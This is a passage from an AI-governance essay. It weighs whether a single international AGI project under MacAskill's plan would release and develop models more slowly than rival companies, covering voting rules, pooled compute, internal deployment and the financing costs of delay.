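Anyone who expects a project with public aims to be slow has to explain who would set its pace, why they would want it to be slow, and what would stop their successors from changing course. The absence of rivals doesn't explain any of this, since having less to lose by waiting isn't in itself a reason to wait.

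In MacAskill's plan, the reason would have to come from member governments. Releasing a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries, so any four of those countries could block a release, however profitable. But governments might also want to release models sooner than a profit-maximising company would, because their citizens would benefit from better AI. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the planner, who counts such benefits, releases new models far more often than the cartel does.

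Hadshar and Davidson add that if a government justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause, even with a large lead. A sole project would also lack some of the pressures that make competing companies more careful. Rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to try to look responsible by publishing safety research.

MacAskill wants a monopoly only so that its governors can slow down. This position is easier to defend than the claim that a developer without rivals won't hurry, but it depends on the governors choosing to slow down.

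### Slow to release but quick to invent

A single project might do research faster or slower than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think the main reason to expect it to be faster is pooled computing power. Three equal companies that each train a frontier model repeat much of each other's work, whereas a merged project could train one model with three times the computing power.

Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used for frontier models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, tripling the project's computing power would put it about nine months ahead of schedule. The tenfold increase that MacAskill also considers would put the project about 20 months ahead, if it could get the chips.

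The merger would bring this gain only once, while bureaucracy could slow the project every year. If the merged project advanced a quarter more slowly than competing companies would have, it would lose the nine months it gained in about three years. So a merger could bring AGI forward if AGI is close and delay it if AGI is a decade away.

With only one developer, fewer independent attempts could slow innovation further. Goldstein and Salib argue that even the leading experts can't predict which approaches will work, so companies have to make many large bets and accept that most will fail.

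A single project could run several teams, but if the same director has to approve all their approaches, the teams are likely to share that director's mistakes. MacAskill thinks some of the best researchers would be reluctant to work for a government, so the project might also struggle to recruit.

Customers might not be able to tell whether research had slowed. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind the major AI products spend months in internal use before their release. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the company came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human involvement than with earlier models. According to Axios, the general public did not get a model of the same class until 9 June.

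Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* raises the possibility that developers will use their most advanced systems only in-house, to automate AI research. A company with competitors can do that only if it can afford to lose customers in the meantime. Hadshar and Davidson note that a sole developer wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with anyone. If it had been using half its chips to serve customers, it could double its computing power for research by switching those chips over. At the growth rate Korinek and Vipra report, that doubling equals about six months of progress.

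Defenders could answer that a well-designed project would control internal use too. Under MacAskill's plan, the founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted model, if that proves technically feasible, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. In principle, these countries could keep a new model even from the project's own researchers. But the plan also says the project should eventually build superintelligence, so the countries would be deciding when to use such models, and they might well use them early.

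Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the central project should only train basic models and test their safety. It would then share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers could then get new products as quickly as they do now, even if the underlying research had slowed down. The arrangement would depend on the project choosing to keep sharing its models, since it wouldn't need to do so to survive commercially.

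### What waiting costs without rivals

Delay costs even a sole developer money, because its chips become outdated whether or not it uses them and its lenders charge interest in the meantime. Suppose a project with no other income borrows $60 billion at 8 percent a year to buy chips that will be worthless after five years. The table shows how much it would have to earn each month after its release, beyond its running costs, to repay the loan within those five years.

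| Delay before release | Debt at release | Monthly earnings needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60.0 billion | $1.22 billion |
| Six months | $62.4 billion | $1.38 billion |
| One year | $65.0 billion | $1.59 billion |
| Two years | $70.4 billion | $2.21 billion |

A two-year delay raises the required earnings by about 80 percent, mostly because the chips have less time left to earn anything.

The debt alone wouldn't make a well-funded project hurry, because the project would owe the money whether or not it released anything. It would lose the income its chips could have earned while it waited, and it couldn't make this up later if waiting didn't delay the date the chips became obsolete. The debt would matter once the project ran short of cash and had to find customers or ask its backers for more.

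A sole AI developer's backers might be willing to wait for revenue. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier companies have been spending all their profits on research, along with hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. But the sums could become much larger. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Even if a government could borrow that much at, say, 5 percent, the interest would be over $4 billion a month. MacAskill would have the developer sell shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, and buyers at the later stages would probably want to see some revenue first.

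These costs give a sole developer some reason to hurry, but competing companies have the same costs and can also lose customers to each other. Defenders of the popular claim are therefore right that rivals make delay more expensive.

They can also point out that a project could avoid some of the cost. It could buy fewer chips or, during a pause, use the chips it has to do safety research or run older models for customers. A government could pay for the whole project in advance and expect no revenue.

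MacAskill's plan would make a pause especially expensive, though, because the project would slow down only after paying for training runs much larger than anyone else's. Its bills would be highest when the pause began, so its members would need to agree beforehand on who would pay those bills.
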